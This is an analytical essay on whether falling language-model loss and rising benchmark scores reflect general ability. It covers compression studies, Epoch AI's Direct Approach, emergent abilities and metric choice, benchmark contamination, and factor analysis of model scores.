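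Patel's invented sceptic objects that having compressed knowledge isn't the same as being able to compress it. Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and knowing the finished theory didn't make him more intelligent. On this view, low loss shows that the training process is good at finding regularities, but not that the trained model could find new ones. Amodei's example of house prices is a partial answer, since a model that continues an unfamiliar pattern of numbers has learned something from the prompt, though something small compared with relativity.

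The practical claim is that models gain general ability at a loss developers can reach. This needs separate evidence because the Chinchilla equation reaches its minimum loss only with infinite compute. Matching people's average loss isn't enough for general ability either. If a token averages four characters, Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 nats per token is about 0.7 bits per character, the same as Gwern's human figure. But the texts differ, and the human figure is uncertain. Gwern cites a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits from Claude Shannon's 1951 experiments, in which people guessed upcoming characters. In a different extrapolation, which he called irresponsible, Gwern estimated that human-level prediction would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute.

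Patel's sceptic says that models already beat people at predicting the next token. If so, they passed people at this long before they could do most human work. A model can make up for failing to follow an argument by knowing millions of names, phrases and writing styles. Gwern's conclusion requires a model to match people on every text, but the loss is only an average across texts.

### What the average leaves out

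Suppose one token in 100,000 is the decisive step in an argument, and a model gives the right token a probability of 1% where an expert would give it 99%. The model's loss on that token is 4.6 nats higher than the expert's, but this raises its average loss by less than 0.00005 nats, or about 0.02% of Chinchilla's reducible loss. Developers could easily miss an improvement of that size, even if it turned a useless proof into a valid one.

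*Dmitry’s Koan* points out that very simple statistics, counts of sequences of up to three or four tokens, can also account for almost all of the loss that a large Llama model removes during training. A program based on these counts can run on a personal computer, but it can't do most of what people use Llama for, so nearly everything they value depends on the small further reduction in loss that Llama achieves.

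The third step of the prediction argument is therefore weaker than it looks. After a model has learned grammar, it can still learn many things from web pages besides reasoning, such as celebrity gossip, forum slang and the habits of individual bloggers. Training favors whatever reduces the average error, regardless of how useful it is to people. Advanced mathematics is rare on the web, so a model may learn a lot of gossip and style before it learns much mathematics.

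This is because mathematics rarely appears in the training text, not because it is always harder to predict. A good model often has a lower loss on a textbook, whose prose is formulaic, than on a rambling blog. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, as Michaud and colleagues assumed, a skill that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times more text. Raising the share of mathematics from one page in a thousand to one in ten would cut the text needed a hundredfold, so better data can raise ability without more compute.

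A weak model gets better at mathematics as it learns to predict web text, because the web includes some mathematics. Once the model is stronger, its loss on web text can keep falling while its mathematics hardly improves.

### Loss and test scores

Loss is also a measure of compression. Arithmetic coding can use any predictor to compress text, using fewer bits for text to which the predictor gave a higher probability. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 public models' scores on 12 benchmarks with how well they compressed recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, using roughly 100 million characters of each. The correlation between average bits per character and average score was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. A model's average score typically differed from the fitted line by about three percentage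 points, and models with quite different architectures fell near the same line.

This is good evidence that loss and ability are related, but the correlation was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages, or general knowledge scores with compression of code. If low loss reflected a single general ability, the choice of text should matter less. The correlation also doesn't show that better compression causes higher scores, since companies with bigger budgets can improve both.

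Some of the scores were also suspect. Alibaba's Qwen models did better in mathematics than their compression predicted, and a check for memorised text suggested that they had trained on benchmark questions, including some from a test set. Huang and colleagues left the Qwen models out of the mathematics fit.

The straight line didn't hold up well for newer coding models. When Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the earlier comparison, which used only Python tests, they found no clear correlation (*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*). They then added other programming languages and tasks such as repairing and explaining code, and briefly trained every model on the expected answer format so that formatting errors wouldn't lower its score. With these changes, bits per character had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the score.

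In a logarithmic relationship, equal reductions in bits multiply the score by about the same factor, so later reductions add more points than earlier ones. This fits Gwern's view that the last bits are the most valuable, at least until scores approach 100%. But the relationship was weak for SQL, a database language. Xuyang and colleagues attribute this to training data dominated by Python.

Loss can fail to predict benchmark scores when training data differ, even if the models share an architecture. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) describes two series of models with the same architecture but very different data that performed differently on two benchmarks, HellaSwag and BBH, at equal compute. It also reports that models with the same loss on a task's validation data can have different scores. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) finds that pretraining data strongly affect how training loss translates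 into loss on other tasks. Two models with similar loss on the same training data tend to do similarly well on other tasks, whatever their architecture.

Researchers disagree about how predictable task performance is. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing results and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. But *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that, for a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a simple power law in the training budget accurately describes the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests.

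These findings are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues predicted scores from the training budget rather than from loss, and held the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. A developer may be able to predict how a larger version of a model will score without knowing how loss produces the score, or how a model trained on other data would score. Sudden jumps on particular tasks make prediction even harder.

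The problem also occurs in chemical language models. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) trained models on 0.7 to 42.4 billion tokens of chemical data. Pretraining loss fell steadily with more data and larger models, but it did not predict performance on some downstream tasks.

### How much compute would human-like text take?

The research group Epoch AI converts loss into an estimate of the compute needed for human-level work, using a method it calls the Direct Approach. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, assume that if an expert can't distinguish a model's work from a person's, the model is at least as competent as the person. They then ask how much text the expert would need to tell the two apart.

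We can work through an example using the Chinchilla equation and two of the figures in Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*:

1. Reducible loss measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is also the average evidence that each token of human text gives an ideal judge, who knows both sets of probabilities.
2. To go from no opinion to 90% confidence, an ideal judge needs about 1.76 nats of evidence on average. Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.247 nats per token, so about seven tokens are enough.
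3. People make slower judges. Epoch AI's median guess is that they need 53 times as many tokens, or about 380 for Chinchilla.
4. An average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. To fool a human judge for that long, a model's reducible loss must fall to 0.017 nats.
5. According to the published Chinchilla equation, this takes about 2 × 10³¹ operations, some 35 million times Chinchilla's training compute.

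The answer depends heavily on guesses. Epoch AI polled its own staff about the slowdown factor and the length of text required, and the 80% range for length is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, a post introducing the Direct Approach, calls it "a very speculative framework". The answer also depends on the choice of fit. The corrected equation by Besiroglu and colleagues lowers the example's total by a factor of roughly 100, to about 2 × 10²⁹ operations.

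Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper bound, because a model might do useful science without imitating human papers. Its interactive model therefore lowers the estimates, so 10³² operations becomes 10³⁰. Combining these lower estimates with projections of spending, chips and algorithms gave a median date of 2029 for AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* reports that plausible changes to the guessed inputs could make the median a few decades later.

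The method also assumes that the scaling law holds far beyond the models used to fit it, and that evidence builds up fairly steadily from token to token. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) points out that a model might write almost perfectly but occasionally make an obvious mistake. A judge would then learn little for a long time and suddenly become certain, which the approximation in step 2 doesn't allow for.

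A more basic problem is that a convincing paper can still be wrong, and a judge who only reads the text may not notice an invented experimental result. Loss could also fall because a model gets better at predicting text that has nothing to do with science. The estimate is therefore a bound only if producing indistinguishable writing requires the ability to do the work.

However, the Direct Approach leaves out reasoning training, which can increase ability with less compute. This training uses reinforcement learning to improve how a model works through problems before answering. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a counterpart that had this training and more time to reason. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, with only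 a small amount of extra compute. The gains depended on a strong pretrained model, but they didn't require anything like the reduction in pretraining loss assumed in the Direct Approach.

### Are the returns too small?

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that scaling laws are evidence of poor returns. In OpenAI's charts for o1, accuracy on competition mathematics rises steadily only when compute grows exponentially, a pattern computer scientists usually associate with brute force. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. In most fields, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources. Ord adds that better algorithms reduce the compute needed but don't change how fast it grows with quality.

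Ord uses the 2020 scaling law to show that the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, if accuracy is one divided by loss. But this treats all loss as error that a model could remove. Half of Chinchilla's total loss would be 0.97 nats, well below the floor in both versions of the Chinchilla equation, so no amount of compute could reach it. For reducible loss, the part above the floor, the power is about 6.5 in the published equation, so each halving still takes roughly a hundred times more compute.

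Better algorithms make up for some of this by cutting the compute needed threefold each year. Ord cites an estimate that training compute also grows fourfold a year. Together, these trends increase effective compute twelvefold a year, or a hundredfold in just under two years. If both continued and data kept up, reducible loss would halve about that often. Developers would still need about 13 times more actual compute for each halving, so this can't go on forever.

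Ord also gives the main reply to his own argument. AI companies had plenty of room to increase spending, and a system that could do much of the world's work would be worth enormous sums. Small improvements in accuracy can also greatly increase what a system can do. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of 100-step tasks in which any mistake causes failure. Halving its error rate to 0.5% per step raises that to 61%.

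Some data on longer tasks support this reply. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compares models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. Ten times more training compute went with tasks about five times longer, so a hundredfold increase would go with tasks 25 times longer, a much larger gain than halving the reducible loss suggests. But task length followed a model's release date more closely than its compute, so other improvements probably explain part of the trend. The post also describes superintelligence as out of reach at this rate without breakthroughs in software or hardware.

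Ord is right that the returns on each unit of compute are low. Whether more compute is worthwhile depends on the value of the extra ability, which loss doesn't measure. Ord also suggests that the inefficiency could mean a better method exists, since people achieve general intelligence without reading the whole internet. Low returns are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that we already have the best recipe than against the claim that the current one can work.

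### Training data in 2026

Training data could run short before money does. In the worked example of a 5,600-token paper, the published Chinchilla equation puts the requirement at about 42,000 trillion training tokens, 30,000 times what Chinchilla used. The corrected equation gives only about 600 trillion because its exponent for data is steeper, so a small change in a fitted exponent can affect whether the shortage looks hopeless or just difficult.

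In 2023, Patel's sceptic assumed a requirement of 10³⁵ operations and estimated that the available data fell short by a factor of 100,000. This implies a supply of a few tens of trillions of good tokens. The 600 trillion tokens needed under the corrected equation would still be more than ten times that supply. Patel's believer argued instead that if a larger internet would have been enough to produce a human-level mind, the recipe must be remarkably good.

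By 2026, leading developers no longer simply trained larger models on more web text in Chinchilla's proportions. They usually go through their data fewer than four times, and the text they repeat is mostly carefully selected. Ordinary web text is still plentiful, but good examples of new proofs, complex software projects or AI research are scarce. Companies pay specialists to do such work and record their reasoning, and they use existing models to generate more training text.

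Reinforcement learning also lets a model produce its own training data by attempting problems. Patel's sceptic doubted that this would extend far beyond games such as Go, where there is always a clear winner. The believer replied that once a model succeeds one time in a hundred, training can reward that success and make it more common. Results such as o1's support the believer on problems whose answers a program can check. For other kinds of work, developers still depend heavily on people to provide examples or judge results, and cheaper chips don't reduce the cost of those people's time.

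## What a smooth benchmark curve can and cannot show

The usual evidence for premise 4, that gains on benchmarks are general, is a chart of test scores rising with training compute. Some scores climb steadily, while others stay near the level of random guessing through a long stretch of scaling and then jump. The scoring rule, the mix of questions and the choice of axis can produce either shape, so a steady climb may not reflect the growth of one general ability, and a jump may not mean that a new ability has appeared.

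### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, and lists dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² training operations. Google's LaMDA models did so until about 10²³ operations. On MMLU, models trained with around 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

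The best evidence for scale comes from Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on it, and GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM kept the same basic design and beat chance after training with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, so the earlier models had failed for lack of compute.

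The same examples were a problem for forecasting, because the small models' results had given no sign of the abilities that appeared in larger ones. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that a hypothesis about unexpected abilities gives researchers little to test unless it names the abilities in advance. They also find the definition far too broad. By this standard human language would be emergent too, because children speak only after several years of effort.

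### All-or-nothing marking

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation in 2023. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and a marker gives credit only if all L tokens are right. If the tokens are independent, the model earns credit with probability p^L. For a ten-token answer this gives:

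| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy per token rises by less than a quarter from the first row to the last, but the score rises more than eightfold. A weaker model that gets half its tokens right would produce a perfect answer about once in a thousand attempts, so it would probably score zero on a 100-question test. Tokens aren't independent, since a mistake in carrying a digit can spoil the next digit too, and Schaeffer and colleagues use the formula only as an approximation.

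"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested this explanation on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. It first replaced all-or-nothing marking with a count of the tokens that would have to change to correct the answer, and the jump became a smooth improvement. It then went back to all-or-nothing marking but added many more questions, and even the smallest models did better than chance. Accuracy also fell with answer length at roughly the rate the formula predicts.

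The pattern was similar in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, where two scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One rule requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. Schaeffer and colleagues also created new "emergent abilities" in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable metric.

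Wei and colleagues had already noticed that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they doubted that a lack of partial credit could fully explain the jumps in scores, because jumps also occurred on tests where the answer is a single choice.

### Jumps that remain

Several later papers argue that at least some of the jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that a smoother metric can reward progress that has nothing to do with the task. The Brier score, one of the disputed metrics, adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On a test with four options per question, each correct equally often, a model that always puts 100% on the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always puts 25% on each has 0.75. The score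 has halved, but neither model has learned anything about the questions. A steadily improving Brier score can therefore hide the point at which a model begins to tell right answers from wrong ones.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks on which performance still jumps under the smoother metrics, including modular arithmetic and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the more practical objection that people often care about the all-or-nothing result, since a program with one wrong token may not run. It adds that researchers may identify the smooth metric only after they have seen the jump, which is too late to predict it.

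In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one for models that could handle the longer sums and one for those that couldn't. The clusters remained when the researchers switched to a continuous metric. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, but most scaling studies train only one model at each size, so their curves jump whenever a run happens to land in the successful cluster.

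They found something similar in a real language model, the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They reset its last layers 80 times and retrained it each time on news articles mixed with MMLU-style questions. When these questions made up 10% of the mix, some runs scored near 0% and others scored 25% or more, where 25% is the level of random guessing. The runs near zero had failed to learn to answer in the multiple-choice format. All the runs with a model three times larger learned it. The jump was real, but the successful models had mostly learned how to answer in that format rather than gained knowledge of the 57 subjects tested.

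A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. That seems right, but neither kind of jump gives premise 4 much support. A real jump can reflect something as narrow as learning a format, and when a jump disappears under another metric, the resulting smooth curve is no easier to interpret.

### A thousand unrelated skills

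Imagine a test of 1,000 skills that have nothing to do with one another. A model learns each one suddenly, when its training compute passes that skill's threshold. The thresholds are spread evenly over the logarithm of compute between 10²⁰ and 10²⁵ operations, so every tenfold increase in compute adds 200 skills:

| Training compute | Skills learned | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0 | 0% |
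| 10²¹ | 200 | 20% |
| 10²² | 400 | 40% |
| 10²³ | 600 | 60% |
| 10²⁴ | 800 | 80% |
| 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 100% |

This is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced. If each fell at random within the range, the average would typically stray from the line by less than two points. If more of them fell in the middle, the curve would be S-shaped.

A model with 1,000 separate skills and no general ability could still produce a smooth benchmark curve, because the skills add up, as they do in Michaud and colleagues' account of loss. If a developer removed all the training data for one skill, the other 999 would be unaffected.

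The average score would follow the same line if all 1,000 questions instead depended on one ability that grew with the logarithm of compute, and if the questions ranged evenly from easy to hard. As compute increased, the model would start answering them correctly in order of difficulty, so we couldn't distinguish the two cases from the average score alone.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that averaging scores across easy and hard questions can also create an apparent threshold, even though scores on each group change smoothly. It recommends analyzing questions separately by difficulty, varying the prompts, and looking inside the network for measures that change before the score does.

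### Predicting scores from compute

Developers would like to know a large model's scores before they pay to train it, and work from 2025 and 2026 shows that they often can. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted this equation to each benchmark:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. C is training compute, and A and α are fitted separately for each test. The curve is S-shaped. Curves fitted only to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error of two percentage points over 12 benchmarks. The error was half a point on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems.

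The researchers fitted the equation only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, so the method works only for tasks on which small models have already begun to improve. They also kept the mix of training data fixed, and their main mix included 15% code and 10% mathematical reasoning, so every larger run included more examples of the kinds of problem in the coding and mathematics tests. The scores should rise predictably whether the models were becoming more capable in general or only better at what the mix contained.

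Forecasts work well when researchers handle each task separately and then average. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) used compute to predict a model's loss on the correct answers of 17 tasks, then used those losses to predict accuracy on each task and an overall score. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, it predicted 38.4% and the model scored 38.7%. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network to predict accuracy from a model's earlier results and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 2.0%, compared with 3.6% for the usual S-shaped curve, because accuracy on some tasks levels off or falls with scale and no single formula fits them all.

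Scores on single tasks are much less orderly than averages across tasks. Lourie and colleagues found many irregular tasks. Scores on some fell with scale, while others went up and down, jumped or showed no trend. Scores on one commonsense test followed a clean trend in one research group's experiments but rose and fell in another's, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other ways. A thousand separate skills would produce predictable averages and unpredictable scores on single tasks, but so would a general learner with noisy results, because averaging cancels noise.

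Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated how well the best models do for a given amount of pretraining compute. They used the scores of about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026, measured after any further training, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute. At 10²⁴ operations, the curve gives 83% on a test of following instructions and 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. For four of the six benchmarks, a curve fitted to one period also described the next period's models well, and the share of models above it was within two percentage points of the expected share.

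Mathematics was the clearest exception. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the best attainable scores for a model with 13 billion parameters at the start and end of the period:

| Benchmark | Earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in MATH) | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

Newer models of a given size often train on more text, so compute per model was probably not constant. Still, a rise from 3% to 94% without more parameters shows how much a change in training can do. Zhang and colleagues attribute the moving limit in mathematics to better algorithms, but more practice on mathematics problems would have moved it in the same direction.

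### Test questions in the training data

The most direct way for training to cover a test is to include its questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They found that the reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

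Reworded copies are harder to catch. The researchers counted a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. They searched all of Olmo 3's later training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, and had a language model judge the closest matches. Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one such duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. The filters that developers normally use to remove test questions caught only 11% of the CodeForces duplicates when combined, and the best single filter caught 6.5%.

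Finding duplicates of MBPP problems is less alarming than it sounds, because one of the exercises is to flatten a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain a function that does this. Duplicates of contest problems are more surprising, although the easier problems were more likely to have them.

Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the other half, which the model had not seen in any form. Training on passages that only resembled the questions barely changed the score. In a more realistic version, they mixed in only four duplicates per 10,000 training examples, their estimate of the natural rate. Scores on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3 and two Qwen models.

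The gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, as the coverage explanation predicts. But the comparison tests were weak. Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the detective puzzles used as the control for MuSR, so a small improvement in reasoning might not have shown up. The training examples also included reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which may explain part of the gain. And the search had found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo 3's actual data, so the experiment shows only how much contamination could raise a score.

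### Training on the kind of task in the test

A developer can prepare a model for a test without using any of its questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models that had only been pretrained, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. Around that time, developers had begun adding instructions and question-and-answer text to pretraining and choosing data by its effect on benchmark scores.

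The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap shrank to half a point on both tests, which was not statistically significant. Giving the extra training only to older models recreated the gap. They scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without it.

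Changing the test format showed that the newer models had become better at multiple-choice tests but hadn't learned more facts for the same compute. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally score a model by which answer it finds most probable as a continuation of the question. Scored this way, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the options and asked the models to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Scoring MMLU by the most probable continuation almost removed their lead on that benchmark.

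The extra practice also lowered the amount of compute at which a jump in performance appeared. Older models began to beat chance on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² operations, but after 64,000 practice questions they did so at 5.6 × 10²⁰, about 23 times fewer. Changing the metric to the Brier score had not removed this jump. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) also found that practice on a task shifts the point of emergence towards weaker models. The compute threshold therefore depends partly on how well the training data prepared the model for the test.

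Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' result counts against the idea that newer recipes used compute more efficiently, at least in models from before reasoning training became common. But after equal preparation, scores still rose with pretraining compute, and the fitted curves explained more than 95% of the variation. A supporter of the scaling hypothesis can point to this steady rise, while someone who accepts the coverage explanation can answer that larger runs usually include more text, and so more of the facts that MMLU tests.

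### Practice environments modelled on tests

Reinforcement learning gives developers more choice about what to prepare a model for. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025) that developers can use all the data they have in pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they have to decide which environments to build, and he had heard that all the companies have teams producing new ones. He said these teams want good scores when a model is released, so they take inspiration from the evaluations, often without meaning to.

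Sutskever thought this might explain why models did so well on hard tests while making basic mistakes at work, such as fixing one bug by bringing back another. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and excels at it. If another student also did very well after only 100 hours, most people would expect that student to have the better career.

This account is plausible, but Sutskever offered no measurements and his knowledge of other companies was second-hand. If he is right, searching the training data for test questions won't reveal the problem, because an environment can be modelled on a test without containing any of its questions. Each environment built for a particular evaluation would also make the recipe longer.

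### Axes, ceilings and new tests

The scale of a chart's compute axis affects how progress looks. A score that gains ten points with every tenfold increase in compute looks steady on a logarithmic axis. On an ordinary axis, the same data would rise steeply and then seem almost flat. Someone can therefore use the same data to argue that scaling works or that it has stalled, depending on which axis they choose.

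Benchmark scores also can't fall much below guessing or rise above 100%, so as models go from failing any test to passing it, their scores will follow something like an S-shaped curve. The test's designers can make the curve less steep by mixing easy questions with very hard ones. Near the top, score differences between models shrink and mislabelled questions begin to matter, so the test no longer shows which model is better.

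Once models pass a benchmark, researchers replace it with a harder one. They rarely publish a test that current models already pass, so scores on a new benchmark nearly always start low and can only rise. To track progress for longer than one benchmark lasts, researchers have to link the old scale to the new one.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examined such joins in records of 62 AI systems up to August 2026. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. METR has revised its task set, and seven systems have results on both versions. Two systems whose time horizons differed by a factor of 10 on the old version would differ by a factor of about 16 on the new one. A trend line that switches from the old version to the new one would therefore steepen even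 if the models improved at the same rate. MMLU-Pro may or may not look like MMLU with a constant amount of added difficulty, depending on which mathematical transformation the analyst applies to the scores.

Estimates of training compute, the horizontal axis, were also missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems in the audit, including every one released in 2026. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. People outside the companies mostly can't plot the scores of the strongest recent models against compute, so they plot them against release dates. The resulting trend combines the effects of more compute, better algorithms and more training tasks.

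### Many benchmarks rising together

Supporters of premise 4 can accept all of this and still point out that scores have risen together on many benchmarks, including new ones. Developers can't train on a test that doesn't exist yet. Spiesberger and colleagues also found that preparing for one benchmark does little for related ones. If so, leaks from a few tests can't explain a rise across dozens.

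Zhang and colleagues tested whether leaked questions had raised models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held that February. Only models released afterwards could have trained on its problems. If they had, they should have scored higher on AIME than their results on an older benchmark, MATH-500, would predict. Among 90 models there was a small difference in that direction, but it could easily have been chance (p = 0.15). Leaked questions probably don't explain much of the progress on this test.

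This argument is strong against leaks but weaker against broader preparation. Training that excludes the 2025 problems may still include thousands of older competition problems of the same type. Benchmarks are also less independent than their number suggests. Many share a format, and the same multiple-choice training closed the gap on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. Many also focus on mathematics, code and exam questions, where a program can check the answers and developers can most easily build training tasks.

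Benchmark scores can rise together even when the skills they test are unrelated, so a common rise proves little. If we divide the thousand unrelated skills at random into ten benchmarks of 100 skills each, all ten scores will rise by about 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and a model that does better on one benchmark will nearly always do better on the others. Scores on an eleventh benchmark made from the same kinds of skill would rise too, even if its designers kept the questions secret until the test.

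We should expect smooth progress on old and new benchmarks whether models are becoming more general or their training is covering more tasks. We can tell these explanations apart only by testing models on tasks unlike anything in training. On those tasks, a model that is becoming more general should keep improving with scale, while one that only has wider coverage should improve little.

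## Whether one general ability underlies the scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explains this. Researchers have since found a similar pattern in language models. If one general ability explains that pattern too, premise 4 is much easier to defend, because a model that improves on any one benchmark has probably improved on many others.

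### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis looks for a few dimensions that account for most of the differences among test-takers. Suppose five models take three tests, with these scores out of 100:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| D | 70 | 50 | 80 |
| E | 90 | 90 | 70 |

A close relative of factor analysis, principal component analysis, takes four steps:

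1. Put the tests on the same scale, so that each has a variance of 1 and the total variance is 3.
2. Work out the correlation between each pair. Here they are 0.92 for mathematics and coding, 0.87 for mathematics and law, and 0.72 for coding and law.
3. Find the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model. In this example the weights are nearly equal, so the sum is close to a plain average. Its variance is 2.68.
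4. Divide by the total. This first component accounts for 2.68 / 3, or 89%, of the variance.

With many models, three unrelated tests would give a share of about 33%, and three perfectly correlated tests would give 100%.

Factor analysis in the strict sense sets aside the variance unique to each test and divides up only the variance that tests share. Percentages from the two methods therefore aren't directly comparable. Both methods use only differences between models, so neither can detect an ability that every model has to the same degree.

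### One large dimension

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used this approach to study scaling without training any models. They collected the scores of 77 pretrained models on eight benchmarks. The first component, a kind of average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflected programming.

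Within each family of models, such as the different sizes of Llama 2, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. But families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute, so Ruan and colleagues used the components instead of compute to predict performance on harder tasks. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. Programming ability mattered most for that prediction, so it depended on more than the general dimension.

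Later studies found a similar pattern in newer models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a leaderboard from July 2026, counting each effort setting of a model separately. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) studied models released up to 2025, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a larger sample. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found one dominant factor even in tests of creativity.

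| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance on the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 benchmarks | Nearly 80% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 81.5% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 benchmarks | 79% |

According to Krakauer, a single factor usually explains 40% to 60% of the variation in people's test scores, which is less than the share a single factor explains among models.

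Researchers disagree about how many smaller dimensions there are. A common check, parallel analysis, keeps only components larger than random data would produce. In Zhu's data, the first component had a variance of 9.53 out of 12, and the second had 0.91, which is less than random data would produce. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) used a looser rule and more benchmarks, and found eight dimensions.

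Zhu also predicted each benchmark's scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. This difference was small but statistically clear with the methods that predicted best, but with another type of method the simple average did better. A single average therefore captures most of the pattern, but not all of it.

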